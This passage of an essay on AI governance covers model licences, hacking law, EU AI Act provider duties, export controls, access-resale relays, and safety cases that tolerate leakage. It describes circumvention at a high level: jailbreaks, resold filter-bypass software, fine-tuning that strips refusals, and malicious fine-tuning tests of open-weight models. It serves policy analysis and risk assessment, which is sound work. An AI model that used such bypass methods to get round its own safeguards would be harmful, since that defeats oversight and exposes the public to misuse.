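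A lawsuit would have been nearly hopeless. Meta would have had to show that the researchers had accepted its terms, though they could have got the weights from somebody else. If Meta had won in America, it would still have needed a Chinese court to enforce the judgment against the Chinese army's academy. Cancelling the licence would not have stopped the researchers from using the model, because they already had it.

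In the second case, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechCrunch reported that a user noticed Kimi's name in the model's identifier, and that Cursor soon confirmed Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Moonshot's licence allows commercial use, but requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor's reported revenue was well above the revenue threshold.

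Cursor may not have broken the licence. Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership, and a separate agreement can replace the terms of a public licence. However, one of Cursor's founders acknowledged that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

Neither developer went to court, so the two cases provide little evidence about whether the licences are legally valid. They do suggest which users a licence is likely to influence. Cursor had customers and a reputation to protect, and naming Kimi would have done it little harm. The army's researchers had no reason to care what Meta thought, and obeying the licence would have meant giving up the model.

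Some legislators rely on licences anyway. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees preserve a system's ability to put hidden labels in AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute as well as the licence, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone owns the weights. Enforcing it still requires that someone discover the change and that California can take action against the licensee.

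### Computer-misuse law and Microsoft's lawsuit

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies even to people who never accepted any terms. It makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and a victim who has lost at least $5,000 in a year can sue for damages and a court order to stop the access.

The act is of little use against a customer who has legitimate access but uses it for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't violated the act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. A paying customer who writes phishing emails with ChatGPT is in much the same position.

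Some scholars argue that a trained refusal is a barrier, and that tricking a model into answering is therefore unauthorised access. Henderson and Lemley find this unconvincing, because a jailbreak is only a differently worded question. They take the same view of fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its refusals, since the user already has the whole model. In 2024 the Copyright Office concluded that bypassing a model's guardrails doesn't violate the federal law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

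The act fits stolen access much better. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had stolen customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and resold the access, along with software for getting around the content filters. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft didn't need to own the model's outputs or show that the defendants had agreed to its terms.

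The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. According to Microsoft, the seizure disrupted the service and led members to blame one another, which helped its investigators. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, but didn't name them because of possible criminal investigations.

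An American court can order the seizure of a website whose address an American company administers, wherever the owner lives. It can also enforce its orders against a defendant in Florida, and perhaps one in Britain, but hardly against one in Iran. Anyone who wasn't caught can set up a new website with newly stolen keys.

Most relays are harder to sue than these thieves because they open their own accounts, often under false names. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the act may cover the deliberate use of fraudulent credentials to evade access restrictions. A defendant could reply that the developer gave the account access, and that lying when signing up only broke the terms of service. The developer's case would be stronger against someone it had already banned by name. Just Security concedes that criminal charges against people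 in China would be hard to enforce under any statute.

A recent decision may give relays another defence. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a district court blocked this in March 2026 because Amazon hadn't authorised it, regardless of what customers had permitted. The Ninth Circuit disagreed on 4 August. It decided that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

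Like Perplexity, a relay operator might claim to be a mere tool. The comparison is poor because Perplexity's customers used their own accounts, whereas a relay's customers use the operator's. But if a court accepted the claim, the developer would have to pursue thousands of buyers, most of them abroad.

### When European law makes a modifier responsible

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes a model or its purpose can take on some of the legal duties of a developer. Regulators enforce these duties even if the original developer doesn't want to sue.

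The Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is a product built around a model. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant as a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changed the model's weights, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company must then manage the risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. William Fry's *The Role of Acceptable Use Policies in AI* warns that even a user who significantly changes a system's intended use could become its provider.

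The Act can also make a provider's instructions legally binding. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that organisations using a high-risk system professionally must follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A hospital that ignored a limit in those instructions would break the law as well as its contract. For most companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

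These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay in May 2026. For uses such as hiring, the new date is December 2027.

Separate rules cover changes to the model itself. Teichmann describes the point at which fine-tuning turns a company into the provider of a new model as one of the Act's biggest grey areas. The Commission had said in guidelines published in July 2025 that a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original amount, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The company's duties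 as provider then cover only the modification. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they don't bind the courts.

Very little fine-tuning comes near this limit. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a clinic's software supplier fine-tunes it on 10 million. Training takes roughly the same compute per token in both cases, so the limit is about 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times what the supplier used. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples. The guideline measures the amount of training, which is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to how much less safe the model became. Teichmann suggests considering how far the model's behaviour has changed, which would be more relevant but would require testing.

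Composer 2 is one of the few models that would qualify. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind it had gone into the Kimi base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base, or about nine times the limit. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it would probably count as the provider.

Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where its model may be used, and another company builds it into a product sold there anyway, that company also becomes the model's provider. European regulators can then hold the company responsible, provided it has a business they can find. They have had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Someone who privately removes a model's refusals to write malicious software is well below the computing limit, and even above it would have little reason to fear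 a rule about documentation.

### Customer checks, sanctions and remote access

American and European courts have little power over a reseller in Beijing, so several proposals target the companies it depends on. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report some foreigners who train large models. The rule would apply to companies that rent out computers on which customers can run their own software. A relay that only buys answers from Claude doesn't rent a computer from Anthropic, so the rule as proposed would mostly not apply to it.

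Lawmakers could extend such a rule to the sale of access to powerful models. All American providers would then have to comply. Anthropic weakened its data retention rule after customers objected, and OpenAI offered to do without one. A legal duty would make it harder for customers to negotiate such safeguards away. However, agents already recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for relays. A useful rule would also have to require some monitoring after the account opens, and many honest customers would have to hand over their documents.

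The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over the internet. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy. The House Select Committee on China argues that China still depends on foreign cloud computing, and that gaps in American policy and enforcement have kept the United States from exploiting that dependence. The bill would also settle some of the doubt about the department's power to issue orders like the one on Fable 5 in June 2026.

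Just Security instead proposes using powers the government already has, starting with the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The president would then declare a national emergency over the copying of American models, ban American cloud companies from supplying the listed developers with computing power for training, and sanction individual researchers and relay operators. If the copying continued, full sanctions would bar the developers from dealing with Americans.

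The results of the first step, adding a company to the Entity List, aren't encouraging. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, in January 2025. In September 2026, American agencies accused Z.AI of copying GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released long after the listing. Just Security itself points out that other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms would help, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. Harsher sanctions might work better, though China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs.

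Feldman also argues that the US government can already act against resellers, who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. GitHub is an American company and would have to obey an order to remove the advertisements. The threat of prosecution could also deter people in the United States who supply relays with accounts, phone numbers or payment cards. It would be much less of a deterrent to the operators, whom the Chinese government mostly leaves alone. US enforcement could therefore make relays more expensive without closing them.

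Open-weight models leave governments with fewer companies to put pressure on. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the most likely chokepoints are the makers of advanced chips and the companies that rent them out. A government could require an American host like Fireworks to verify its customers, but this would not restrict people who run a smaller model on their own laptops.

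## How much leakage a safety claim can tolerate

No combination of technical and legal measures will stop all forbidden use. Whether a safety claim still holds despite this leakage depends mostly on the harm in question.

### Harms that add up and harms that happen once

Suppose spammers ask a model for 10 million messages a month, and each message does about the same small amount of damage. A filter that blocks 99% of the requests leaves 100,000 messages and removes 99% of the damage. The spammers could get back to 10 million messages by sending 100 times as many requests, but this would cost them money and make their accounts easier to spot.

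Now suppose that 1,000 people try to use a model to build a weapon that could kill thousands, and that each would have a 10% chance of success without safeguards. Safeguards that stop 99% of these successes leave each person a 0.1% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and n is the number of attempts. Both figures are illustrative. The safeguards have cut the expected number of successes from 100 to one, the same proportion as for spam, but a single success is the disaster they were supposed to prevent. To bring the chance of any success down to 1%, they would have to stop about 99.99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

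Real attempts aren't independent, because people share methods. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that somebody publishes a jailbreak that makes all 1,000 attempts succeed, and that otherwise they all fail. Each attempt still has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but the chance that any succeed is also 0.1%, compared with 63% if they were independent. If the jailbreak is published, however, 1,000 disasters happen at once. A developer whose safeguards could fail in this way learns little from a year without incidents.

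The number of attempts is just as uncertain. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten tries. But n in the formula is the number of whole projects, and one forbidden answer is a small part of building a weapon. If only ten groups in the world could finish such a project, the formula gives about 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users will probably lack the skill or motive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern.

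However, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, people who can't remove the safeguards themselves can download a copy of the model from someone who has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes detailed profiling of potential attackers as an underexplored part of testing, so developers have little information for estimating n.

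Attackers may also be held back by something other than access to a model. Somebody who wants to make a pathogen but has no laboratory gains little from a stolen password to a model. Access probably matters more for hacking, which requires little equipment beyond a computer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) asks anyone who claims that a restriction delays misuse to name the groups it affects, the substitutes each group has, and how well each group could turn extra capability into action. It also warns that the lag between closed and open models isn't the same as the time an attacker needs to find a substitute.

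These objections make 63% a poor forecast, but the percentage of requests blocked still can't support a safety claim by itself. Developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. To rule out such an attack, a developer has to estimate who might attempt one and how much the safeguards would hinder them.

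### A safety case for safeguards

Clymer and colleagues work through a safety case for a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a set threshold when its safeguards are on.

The developer starts by measuring how much work it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team (people who attack a system to test it) tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils and how long it takes. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer tells members when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

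The developer then estimates the uplift, meaning how much the assistant increases the risk compared with a world without it. The annual risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts R with no assistant. Safeguards affect only p(t), by making each stage of a project take longer.

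For example, suppose an attacker would make five requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, and safeguards add two days of jailbreaking per request. Each request then takes 2.2 days instead of 0.2. An attacker who gives up after 60 days gets about 27 answers, which would have taken five and a half days without safeguards. Under this model, the attacker therefore has the same chance of success after 60 days as an unhindered attacker has after five and a half.

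Testing continues after release, because far more people then look for jailbreaks than any red team could include. The hypothetical developer pays for reports of new jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. It also simulates what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to finish their projects. The developer therefore has enough time if it can repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access within a month. A month would be much too slow if an attacker needed only a few days.

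Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They say some of their assumptions are false, but that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also find the argument hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

Relays and stolen accounts weaken the estimate of how long a ban delays a user. The red team can't legally buy stolen logins, so the developer has to rely on experts' guesses about people who do. If a banned user can return through a relay within minutes, a ban adds almost nothing to the 2.2 days. The safety case also assumes that probably nobody outside the company is both willing and able to remove the safeguards. A thief who copied the weights could remove them, and customers can pressure a company to weaken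 them, as Anthropic's did when they objected to its data retention rule and got it relaxed.

### Testing as if the restrictions had failed

A developer can avoid estimating how often restrictions fail by testing the model as if they had already failed. The simplest way is to test a version that doesn't refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model. A harsher test is to also train that version to be as dangerous as possible. If the resulting model still can't do serious harm, the safety claim doesn't depend on who has the model.

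OpenAI ran the harsher test before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this test malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train this one much further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused.

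To make gpt-oss better at biology, OpenAI researchers trained it to use a web browser, answer biology questions, and find mistakes that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. To make it better at hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that published the solutions.

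The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

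The hacking training made little difference. Every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which the training didn't fix.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for models that could, for instance, meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below that threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

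That conclusion has several weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Their training data was limited and contained no previously unknown software flaws from the real world. They used simple tools, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

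METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was most concerned that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for "High". This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. If o3 was just below the threshold, it is weak reassurance that another model scores about as well. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but didn't share them with METR.

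The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Nor was METR asked about an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post and had one reference to a confidential draft removed, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

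OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove the refusals. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions without them have appeared since the release. The article also objects that the decision to release rests entirely on each developer's judgement. OpenAI's study is still much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it tests what an attacker could do with the weights.

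### The successors of 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, applied part of this method to its open-weight Inkling models. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, tested them on weapons and hacking tasks, and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. The post doesn't mention further training in biology or hacking, so this test was probably easier to pass than OpenAI's. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release.

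*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Z.AI and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before publishing any model's weights. It also recommends that an open model count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer can't add protection later. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through an API, and finally as weights. Now that the weights are public, Z.AI can't withdraw them if Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking ability proves right.

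Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open-weight model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means Beam doesn't materially worsen the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also judged its model's release unlikely to add catastrophic chemical or biological risk.

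Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, but over many releases it can justify a large increase in danger. If each of 12 models scores 5% higher than the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the last model scores about 80% higher than the original baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk.

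### Theft, resale and open release in developers' policies

The largest developers publish safety policies on what they will do as models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that these policies require stronger protection of the weights and stronger safeguards on use when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. The policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment.

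Theft is the easiest of the three to include in a scoped claim. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires signatories to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. A developer can then claim, for example, that its weights are safe from criminal gangs but not from the most capable state agencies.

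A policy that divides protection between weights and safeguards covers resale less well. A developer could secure its weights and keep every classifier working while thousands of relays hid who was using the model. Developers mostly address resale through terms of service and partner contracts, so a safety claim that depends on bans or on knowing the customer needs a separate estimate of how much resale occurs.

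Developers differ most on open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Meta, which published the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, offers both hosted products and open models. A test of a hosted product with its classifiers on can't justify releasing the same model's weights.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions in some policies that let a company reduce its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. This may be true, but one careless release can then lower the protection on several other models, and customers may not realise that a safety claim depends on a competitor's behaviour.

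Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules for risk reports, outside review of them, and an appendix on competitors. A policy that a company can rewrite is a weak basis for a long-term claim, which is one reason to put the conditions in the claim itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, and to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one.

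### Rewriting an unconditional claim

Suppose a developer says, "Our model is safe because it won't help anyone make a biological weapon." A scoped version might read as follows, with invented figures:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, this model gives novices with less than $30,000 no significant help towards a known biological weapon. This claim covers access through our API and two named clouds with the biology classifiers on, but not fine-tuned versions or copies of the weights. In December 2026, outside testers needed a median of 60 hours to obtain one forbidden answer. We estimate that 1% of active accounts are resold or stolen, and our argument holds for up to 3%. We will suspend general access within 48 hours if the estimate exceeds 3%, or if testers find a universal jailbreak that we can't block. If anyone copies the weights, this claim no longer holds.

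The leakage estimate matters even though the classifiers check everyone, because the 60 hours include time added for bans. The more resold accounts there are, the less time a banned user is likely to lose. The developer could estimate leakage by investigating 3,000 active accounts chosen at random, but not by counting bans. If reviewers identified 18 of the 3,000 as resold or stolen, the measured rate would be 0.6%. The developer could also pay testers to set up 100 disguised accounts. If the reviewers recognised only 60 of those, the true rate would probably be closer to 1%.

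Even if 0.1% of accounts were resold, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing no resold accounts (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). On a service with 100 million accounts, 0.1% is 100,000 accounts. Sampling can therefore support a claim about spam much better than a claim that no terrorist has access.

The claim needs an expiry date because people find new jailbreaks and rivals release new models. Some changes should end the claim sooner. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to a model's training, its tools or the way the developer releases it. Missing the date must also have consequences, or the old claim will remain on the website. If the developer hasn't renewed the claim by 30 June, general access should stop until it does.

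A withdrawal trigger should state a numerical leakage limit and a deadline, because a company will be reluctant to shut down a product that earns money. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what should pause a staged release, and plans to publish stop conditions. Withdrawal can be quick when the developer controls access, as the same-day shutdown of Fable 5 showed. An outside reviewer with access to the leakage data could check whether the developer had crossed its own limit.

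A developer that publishes a model's weights can let a safety claim expire but can't withdraw the model. The gpt-oss study supports a claim about what a well-funded attacker could do with OpenAI's training methods in 2025. Someone with the same weights can now use newer methods, or train the model on answers from stronger models. The developer therefore has to leave a margin for future improvements, and it can't measure how large that margin should be.
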